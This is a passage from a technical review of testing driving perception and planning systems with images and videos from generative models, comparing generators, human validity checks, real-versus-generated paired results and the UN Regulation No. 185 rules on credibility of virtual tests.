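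Most of the gain from large steps came from handwritten digits, where small steps seldom caused a failure within 250 rounds. On the other four tasks, large steps added 163 apparent failures but only 15 true misclassifications. For house numbers, both settings produced 27 true misclassifications, but people had to inspect 244 images to find them with large steps, compared with 135 with small steps. For the diffusion model, large steps raised the number of apparent failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number of true misclassifications from 15 to 4.

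The three kinds of generator also differ in cost. These are the times on one graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090:

| Images | VAE: training, one image | GAN: training, one image | Diffusion: fine-tuning, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 min, 0.3 ms | 9 min, 0.7 ms | 6.8 h, 0.96 s |
| House numbers | 1.6 h, 4.1 ms | 1.4 h, 1.8 ms | 9.5 h, 1.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h, 2.5 ms | 7.5 h, 1.7 ms | 6.0 h, 1.9 s |
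| ImageNet | 42 h, 12 ms | 15 days, 21 ms | 30 min, 1.9 s |

The 30 minutes spent fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for ImageNet are not comparable with the 15 days spent training the GAN, because the GAN was trained from scratch on all 1,000 classes, while Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model only for teddy bears and pizzas. In a search, the time per image matters more than the training time, because every round needs 25 new images.

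For CIFAR-10 with large steps, at these speeds, each GAN search would spend about one second generating images and each diffusion search about 11 minutes. All the diffusion searches together would take about 16 hours and yield 37 true misclassifications. At the rate in the table, a tester would need about 510 apparent failures from the GAN to get the same number. Generating them would take around ten minutes, but people would have to inspect 510 images instead of 87. At five seconds per image, the extra inspection would take one person about 35 minutes, so the GAN may still be the better choice when graphics cards are scarce.

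### Moving codes towards the average

Another way to get more valid images is to avoid unusual latent codes. Many GANs allow this through *truncation*, which moves a code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and with ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more typical and usually clearer, but also more alike. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how this affects tests from Mimicry, which mixes the codes of two classes.

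For each setting, they collected 25 failures and asked two assessors whether each image was a valid example of its intended class. A "yes" therefore means both that the image is valid and that its label is preserved. They measured diversity as the average difference between pairs of accepted images, using the features of a pretrained network. In the adaptive setting, the program lowers ψ only for codes whose images the classifier does not recognise clearly at ψ = 1, and stops once the classifier recognises the image clearly.

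| Images | Setting | Accepted out of 25 | Diversity | Accepted failures per 100 starting codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| Digits | ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| Digits | Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| Clothing | No truncation | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Clothing | ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Clothing | Adaptive | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
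| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |

On digits, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of accepted images and reduced diversity by about a fifth. On clothing, people already accepted almost every image without truncation, so truncation added only one accepted image and reduced diversity by nearly a third. With stronger truncation (ψ = 0.5), the number of accepted digits fell back to 17 and diversity fell to 0.143.

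The adaptive setting avoided much of this trade-off on digits and clothing because it did not change good codes. It also recovered codes that the program would otherwise have discarded, which produced 12 of the 15 accepted digits. Images from these recovered codes tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change causes a failure. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting made almost no difference.

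With 25 images per setting, the rise from 11 to 20 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 13 to 17 could easily be. The diversity measure is also of limited use for test planning because it doesn't show which images disappeared. Truncation removes the codes furthest from the average, and for signs those may include the heavily worn or strangely lit examples that the tester most needs. CIT4DNN instead looks for rare codes. Merabishvili and colleagues expect the guidance scale of a diffusion model to involve a similar trade-off, but they did not test a diffusion model.

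### Using human performance to limit the variation

A tester can first establish how much change people tolerate and then require the recogniser to tolerate the same amount, which avoids asking people about every finished image. Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed this in 2020 in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. Each of their requirements specifies a change defined by a formula, the range over which the change does not affect what people see, and how each output should respond. For example, if a program shifts a pedestrian to the left, the detector's box should move by the same amount and the label "pedestrian" should stay the same.

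A program finds the range by increasing the change step by step until an *oracle* indicates that people would notice it or would no longer recognise the object. In their example, Hu and colleagues added random noise to a street photograph and used a formula that estimates whether people can see a distortion. The formula gave a limit of 0.067 for the variance of the noise. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original photograph. Finding the car is an improvement, but it still breaks the requirement, which compares the two outputs with each other and not with the truth.

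The example also shows the risk of replacing human judgement with a formula. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means that pixels typically change by about a quarter of the full brightness range, which people would notice. A follow-up, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), used human judgements. According to Ghobari and colleagues, who reused its data, crowd workers had at most 200 milliseconds to decide whether an altered CIFAR-10 picture showed a car. In 80.7% of cases, the majority gave the altered picture the same label as its original.

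Hu and colleagues limit the method to changes that a formula can describe. It cannot yet handle a pedestrian's change of clothes, for example, which is the kind of change that generative models make. A tester could still adapt the method by using distance in the latent space as the amount of change. Drivers would look at "30" signs generated at increasing latent distances from a clear starting image, and the recogniser would have to identify the signs correctly up to the distance at which the drivers begin to hesitate. The search by Speth and colleagues already has such a limit, ε, but they chose its values without asking people where the signs become unreadable.

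### Who judges, and what happens when they disagree

Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for judging images of digits and pizzas, which almost anyone can recognise. Both crowd studies accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and included an easy image in every survey to catch careless answers. But for photographs, the list of possible answers included the intended class. A worker who sees "pizza" on the list may accept a vague round shape that they would not have called a pizza unprompted.

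Judging specialised images requires specialist knowledge. In the power-grid study, two trained labellers could spot distorted or nonsensical pictures, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the edit, so the company's experts had to check every image the labellers had passed. Traffic signs require less expertise, but still some. Most people can read a speed limit, but someone who has never driven in Germany may not know the sign that ends a ban on overtaking, and might reject a valid image of it.

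How a study counts disagreements between judges changes its results considerably. For SINVAD's 100 house numbers, both judges accepted 67 images, both rejected seven, and they disagreed on 26. Riccio and Tonella drop the 26 and report 90% validity. Maryam and colleagues also treat disagreements as unusable but divide by all the failures, which would give 67% here. The two studies' percentages are therefore not comparable, and part of the apparent difference between them comes from how they count disagreements. The lower figure fits the definition of validity better, because a person probably can't label an image with confidence if two judges disagree on it.

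None of these studies used traffic signs. House numbers, the nearest equivalent to speed limits because both are digits in street photographs, gave some of the worst results for label preservation. Signs with a unique shape may do much better, because a generator would have to change the whole outline before people saw a different sign. A tester can measure this for a particular generator and recogniser by asking drivers to judge randomly chosen failures. They would need to judge about 300 to estimate the share of true misclassifications to within six percentage points, and more to give separate figures for speed limits and other groups of signs.

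## Comparisons between results on generated and on real images

A driver who looks at a generated "30" sign can confirm that it is readable and still a "30", so if the recogniser classifies it as something else, that is a true misclassification. Engineers also need to know whether the recogniser would misclassify a photograph of the same sign in the same conditions, and people can't judge that by looking at the generated image. A network can react to details that people barely see. Tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, for example, can make a classifier label it as a different animal, and a generator may leave traces of this kind in every image it produces. Conversely, a picture that looks artificial to people may still contain the edges and shapes that the network relies on, in which case the network will give the same answer as for a photograph.

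Any difference between generated and real images that changes how the system under test behaves is part of the *domain gap*. Comparing two whole sets of images, such as Synset and GTSRB, measures it only roughly, because one set may contain harder conditions. Gains from retraining, such as DESIGNATE's, don't show which failures on generated images would also occur on photographs. To find that out, a tester needs both a photograph and a generated image of each scene.

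### One street, photographed and generated

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, made such pairs from the street scenes of Cityscapes. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a photograph and its label map.
2. Give the label map to vid2vid, a GAN that turns a sequence of maps into a video, and let it generate the street again.
3. Run the same segmentation network, HRNetV2-W48, on the photograph and on the generated image.
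4. Compare both outputs with the shared label map and compute the intersection over union, both for each class and averaged over the classes.
5. Correlate the scores on the photographs with the scores on the generated images.

If pᵢ is the score on photograph i and gᵢ the score on its generated partner, the correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²),

where p̄ and ḡ are the averages. It is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

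The researchers made two sets of pairs. Set A uses the 500 validation images that come with detailed label maps. These images are often separated by jumps in time, which lower the quality of vid2vid's output. Set B has 15,000 images from smoother sequences, labelled by a stronger segmentation network. That network is related to the one under test, so the two may make some of the same mistakes, which would not count as errors on the photographs.

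The correlation was about 0.7 for both cars and people, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. It was also fairly high for roads, buildings and vegetation, but relatively low for the sky, although the network recognised the sky well in both kinds of image. The correlation for the average over all classes in an image was only 0.40 in set A and 0.46 in set B. That average gives every class the same weight, so a few pixels of a rare class can affect it as much as all the pixels of the road.

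Part of the correlation probably comes from the label map that the real and generated images share. A distant car that covers 50 pixels is harder to outline than one that fills a quarter of the frame, whether the image is real or generated. The two scores would rise and fall together to some extent even if the generated cars looked unlike real ones. Comparing only cars of similar size would show how much of the 0.7 correlation remains.

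The label map also omits lighting. If low sun hides a pedestrian in the photograph, vid2vid receives only the pedestrian's outline and may draw a clearly visible person. The experiment therefore tests whether failures caused by the arrangement of a scene recur, but provides little evidence about failures caused by glare, fog or darkness, which matter more for a sign recogniser. A segmentation network also only has to mark which pixels belong to a sign, not read it.

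### What a correlation of 0.7 permits

With a correlation of r = 0.7, a straight-line prediction from the generated score accounts for r² = 49% of the variation in the real score. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.49) = 0.71 times the error from always guessing the average real score, a reduction of about 29%.

A tester cares more about whether the worst cases match. Suppose the tester picks the lowest-scoring 10% of the generated images. If both scores followed a joint normal distribution, about 47% of the matching photographs would also be in the lowest-scoring 10% of their set, compared with 10% for a random choice. At r = 0.4, the correlation for whole images, the share would be about 27%. These are rough estimates because real scores do not follow that distribution exactly.

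A tester can therefore use such a generator to decide which scenes to photograph or stage first, because the search will find real weaknesses several times as often as chance would. But a generated failure is not necessarily a real one, since roughly half of the worst generated cases would not be among the worst real ones.

The tester also cannot infer a failure rate from the correlation, because correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If every generated image scored 0.3 lower than its photograph, r would be 1, but a test that requires a score of at least 0.6 would reject many generated images whose photographs pass.

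A sign classifier is either right or wrong about each image, so counting the pairs in which it fails is simpler and more informative than correlating scores. Suppose a classifier misreads 1,000 of 10,000 generated signs and 200 of the matching photographs, and 120 pairs fail in both versions. Then 12% of the failures on generated signs also occur on the matching photograph, and the generated signs reveal 60% of the failures on photographs. The first figure could not exceed 200 / 1,000 = 20%, even if every misread photograph had a misread generated partner. If a classifier fails much more often on generated images than on photographs, most of the generated failures must therefore be false alarms, provided that the pairs match in content and conditions.

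### Errors that differ in kind

A network can also get the same score on two images while making different errors, such as missing the left half of a car in the photograph and the right half in the generated image. Rosenzweig and colleagues made two further comparisons to look for such differences.

For each class, the researchers measured which other classes the network confused it with. In set B, the confusions were similar in generated and real images for large classes such as road, pavement and building. In both, the network mostly mistook pavement for road or building. The confusions differed for other classes. The researchers conclude that errors do not always carry over between the two kinds of image and that generated images may be suitable for testing only some classes.

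They then tried to tell from the network's output alone whether the input had been a photograph. A program computed 35 measures for each connected region in the output, such as size, shape and how uncertain the network was along the region's edge. A second program learned rules from 80% of the regions and applied them to the rest. Although each rule consisted of a single condition, the rules distinguished photographs from generated images with high accuracy. They worked even better on regions the network had got completely wrong.

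The network behaves recognisably differently on generated streets than on real ones, even in classes where its scores are close. In set A, most of the rules concerned the edges of regions, probably because vid2vid has trouble drawing them. But a difference in how uncertain the network is along the edge of a car matters little if it finds the car in both images. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that practical testing may not require closing the gap completely. The rules were less accurate on the better images of set B, which suggests that improving the generator makes the network behave more as it does on real images.

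The pairs are meant to justify tests on scenes that nobody has photographed. The researchers took label maps from the driving simulator Carla, generated street images from them with the same vid2vid model and ran the network on these images. The average score was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the generated Cityscapes images of set A. The Carla streets have no matching photographs, so the drop may come from harder scenes or from label maps that differ from those used to train vid2vid. The method assumes that simulated and real label maps are more alike than simulated and real pictures. That is plausible, but the generated images can still contain new flaws. One had an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign, which would be a serious problem in a test of sign detection.

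### Perception networks on generated driving videos

Vid2vid is old by current standards. Newer generators, called driving world models, produce videos from several cameras at once and are often conditioned on the positions of lanes and vehicles. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong et al., 2025) compared such models on 24 measures, including human ratings and the performance of perception networks trained on real recordings.

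The table shows those networks' scores on four tasks: mapping the surroundings, detecting objects in three dimensions, tracking them over time, and predicting which parts of the space are occupied. Higher scores are better, and the last row is the benchmark's reference maximum.

| Source of the videos | Map | Detection | Tracking | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 35.6% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 26.1% |
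| DriveDreamer-2 | 33.6% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 26.8% |
| DreamForge | 30.3% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| X-Scene | 27.2% | 29.9% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| OpenDWM | 27.6% | 22.0% | 6.9% | 24.8% |
| MagicDrive | 18.3% | 22.4% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Reference maximum | 40.6% | 44.7% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

Even on videos from DiST-4D, the best model overall, the detection score was 26% below the maximum and the tracking score was 58% below it. The gap is probably largest for tracking because tracking also requires each car to look the same from one frame to the next.

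Ten annotators rated the videos from 1 to 10. OpenDWM received the highest average for realism, 2.76, but its videos gave the lowest detection and tracking scores of the six generators. Choosing the generator that looked most real to people would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst for testing detection. Liang and colleagues suspect that OpenDWM's videos match the cameras and streets of the test data less closely because it was trained on several datasets. The comparison is somewhat uneven because DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 are also given real frames to start from.

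No model was best on every measure, and the average human ratings were only about 2 to 3. Some later generators may look much better. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 experts rated videos of 60 driving scenarios and gave averages of about 4 to one existing generator, HorizonDrive, and about 2 to another, UniMLVG. The two studies' ratings are not comparable because the judges and videos differed, but the second study shows that ratings can differ greatly between generators.

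The perception scores are also ambiguous. Liang and colleagues take a low detection score as evidence that the generator is poor, but a tester using the same videos to assess the detector would take it as evidence that the detector is poor. Only a matching real recording can decide between these explanations. Averages over whole sets don't help much, because they don't show whether the detector misses the same cars in the real and generated versions.

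### Realistic frames and realistic motion

For a system that uses several frames, the motion in a video also has to be correct. A sign should grow steadily as the car approaches, and a vehicle ahead should not vanish. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) examined this for 14 video generators, from general-purpose commercial ones to models built for driving. Its 400 starting scenes deliberately mix weather, times of day and regions, because the usual collections consist mostly of clear daytime driving. Each model received a front-camera image and produced 100 frames. In half of the scenes, it also received a path for the camera to follow.

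A program reconstructed the camera's path from the finished video and measured its average distance from the requested one. Other programs rated the picture quality and followed each road user through the video. If one disappeared, a vision-language model judged whether it had a normal reason, such as leaving the frame. These are some results for the scenes with a requested path:

| Generator | Type | Picture quality (higher is better) | Videos without unexplained disappearances | Path error (lower is better) |
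|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | General | 0.574 | 94.7% | 33.4 |
| Kling 2.1 | General | 0.547 | 97.1% | 30.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | Physical world | 0.476 | 89.9% | 22.4 |
| Vista | Driving | 0.415 | 86.8% | 19.7 |
| UniFuture | Driving | 0.401 | 87.6% | 20.2 |

Zhou and colleagues found that the general models made better images, but the driving models followed the requested path more closely. No model combined strong realism with precise motion. The path errors are partly uncertain because blur or repeated textures can make the program reconstruct the path incorrectly. The requested path was also an optional input, so models that cannot accept one were at a disadvantage.

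The division persists in newer models. In *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark of vehicle motion, the general model LTX-Video 2.5 came first on the usual visual measures, and the four driving models took the last four places. But one of them, DrivingWorld, came first for vehicle motion.

In about one in eight of Vista's videos, a road user disappeared without explanation. This could cause the same kind of false failures as the cars that DESIGNATE's GAN left out. Zhou and colleagues left testing driving software on the generated videos for later work. Their results help a tester choose a generator, but provide no evidence about whether failures on generated videos would also occur on real roads.

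### Planners on generated video

Most recent comparisons that use matching real recordings concern planners, which decide where the car should go, rather than perception. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, used a planner that turns camera images directly into a path. Its diffusion model generates a video from the positions of road users, the road map, the car's own movement, the weather and the sun's angle, which is calculated from the time, date and place. The generated video can therefore match the real one in lighting as well as layout, which a label map alone doesn't allow.

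The planner produces a slightly different path each time it runs, so the researchers compared sets of paths. For every scene they let it plan ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one, and measured how far apart the two sets are:

T = (1/20) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖rᵢ − gⱼ‖ + (1/20) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖rᵢ − gⱼ‖.

Here rᵢ is a path from the real video, gⱼ is one from the generated video, and the minimum picks the nearest path in the other set. A program then randomly splits the 20 paths into two groups of ten and recomputes T, repeating both steps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger T than the original grouping, the planner has responded differently to the two videos. Even with perfect videos, chance would produce such a result in 5% of scenes, so the best possible pass rate is 95%.

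The table also gives the Fréchet video distance (a version of the Fréchet inception distance for videos) and the planner's average error against the path the car actually took.

| Videos | Fréchet video distance | Planning error over 5 s | Scenes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.755 | – |
| Generated, same conditions | 39.9 | 0.859 | 69.6% |
| Generated without the positions of road users | 39.0 | 1.122 | 55.3% |
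| Generated, rain | 151.3 | 0.874 | 69.3% |
| Generated, midnight | 493.4 | 0.876 | 67.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the planner's responses to the matched and real videos as broadly similar, but the pass rate can overstate this similarity. A pass means only that the test found no difference, and with just ten paths per video it can miss moderate ones. More than half of the scenes passed even when the generator was not given the other vehicles' positions. In many of those scenes, the traffic may not have affected the route. The planner also receives text giving the car's recent speed and an instruction such as "turn left", which would often be enough to plan a reasonable path.

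The Fréchet distance performed worse. It barely changed when vehicles were in the wrong places, but it rose more than twelvefold for night videos, which the researchers considered about as realistic as the others. Night driving is rare in their data, so the increase mostly reflected the unusual condition. A tester who used the distance to approve generated images would reject images of the conditions that the test plan lacks.

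The domain gap is also large compared with the effects a tester would want to measure. Replacing real videos with generated ones raised the planning error by 0.105, while changing the generated weather from dry to rain raised it by 0.016 and changing noon to midnight raised it by 0.011. Comparisons between generated conditions are still useful if the gap is the same in both and cancels out, but the study does not establish that it is. On real recordings, the planner's error was 0.854 in rain and 0.737 at night, compared with 0.755 overall. The slightly lower error at night may be due to lighter traffic, so these recordings cannot be used to check the small increase in the generated videos.

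As with DESIGNATE, training gives indirect evidence that the images are useful. After further training on a million generated videos and then on real ones, the planning error on real recordings was 0.733, compared with 0.747 after further training on real videos alone.

All these comparisons are *open-loop* tests, in which the planner's decisions do not affect the next frame. In a *closed-loop* test, the car moves as the planner decides, and the generator has to produce the view from the new position. Liang and colleagues measured planning error on videos from six other generators and ran closed-loop tests with five of them. The planners' open-loop error on generated videos was 0.53 to 0.58, close to the reference value of 0.51, but in the closed-loop tests they completed only 7% to 14% of the route before colliding, leaving the road or timing out.

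Small errors probably accumulate in the closed loop. A slightly wrong picture leads to a slightly wrong turn, and the next picture then has to show a view that was never recorded. But Liang and colleagues list no reference value for route completion, so the results don't show how far the same planners would have got with perfect images. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) advises against using open-loop error in place of a closed-loop result. It also recommends reporting rare events separately, because average city driving is a weak test.

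None of these planning results shows that a perception system would make the same mistakes on real and generated images. A planner may choose the same path even if a sign is unreadable, as long as it doesn't need the sign at that moment. Wang and colleagues' videos are only 128 × 128 pixels, too few to show the digits on most speed-limit signs. For perception, the paired experiment by Rosenzweig and colleagues is still more relevant, although its generator is much older.

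### What UN Regulation No. 185 asks of virtual tests

How well virtual tests predict real behaviour will soon matter for vehicle approval. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent person.

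Sources differ on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. UN News expected it to do so about a month after the vote, while the software company Foretellix gives January 2027. The official notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) supports the later date. It gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation, which is legally a draft until then, counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

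The regulation contains few fixed tests. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a *safety case* than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the parallel global technical regulation also emphasises the safety case and sets no single performance threshold.

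Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these requirements, but the quoted wording is specific. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD (*operational design domain*) means the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and technical failures, and the tests must cover conditions at and beyond the limits of the domain. Assessors look at virtual, track and road tests together, so evidence from one kind of test can fill a gap in another.

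One way to define such a metric would be to set a target number of images for each combination in a plan like the one with 68,800 combinations for traffic signs. Coverage of a VAE's latent space would be harder to defend, because its cells do not correspond to named driving conditions.

Credibility concerns the *toolchain*, all the programs that together produce a virtual test. Under *ADS* (2026), an explanatory proposal from the European Commission, assessors may run their own confirmatory tests virtually, but these should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. The manufacturer therefore has to establish where its simulation can be trusted, rather than claim generally that it is realistic.

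UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* contains much of the detail. It sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples, including some on the credibility of simulations. UNECE scheduled a revised version for September 2026, and a new series of workshops on applying the regulation began on 15 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### The rules for driver assistance

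Many cars that read signs do not drive themselves. Systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible come under a separate text, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which is already in force. Its Annex 5 sets out principles for judging the credibility of virtual toolchains, so a manufacturer that wants to use simulation as evidence faces this assessment for driver assistance as well as for automated driving. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, also include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. The European Commission's research centre has published guidance on these rules in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024).

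Common rules for virtual tests of other vehicle equipment are still under discussion. According to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, most participants at a workshop in May 2026 wanted to base these rules on the regulation for automated driving. They had yet to agree on definitions, uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

Neither the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes nor UNECE's summaries of the regulation and its guidance mention generative models. They refer to virtual testing in general, so a GAN or diffusion model that supplies test images would presumably count as part of the toolchain. These sources also give no correlation or pass rate above which a generator is credible. A manufacturer could offer paired results as evidence, with separate counts for each group of signs and each condition. If all its pairs came from daylight and rain, it would not have shown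 that the toolchain works for night images, even if generated night images filled many combinations in the test plan.
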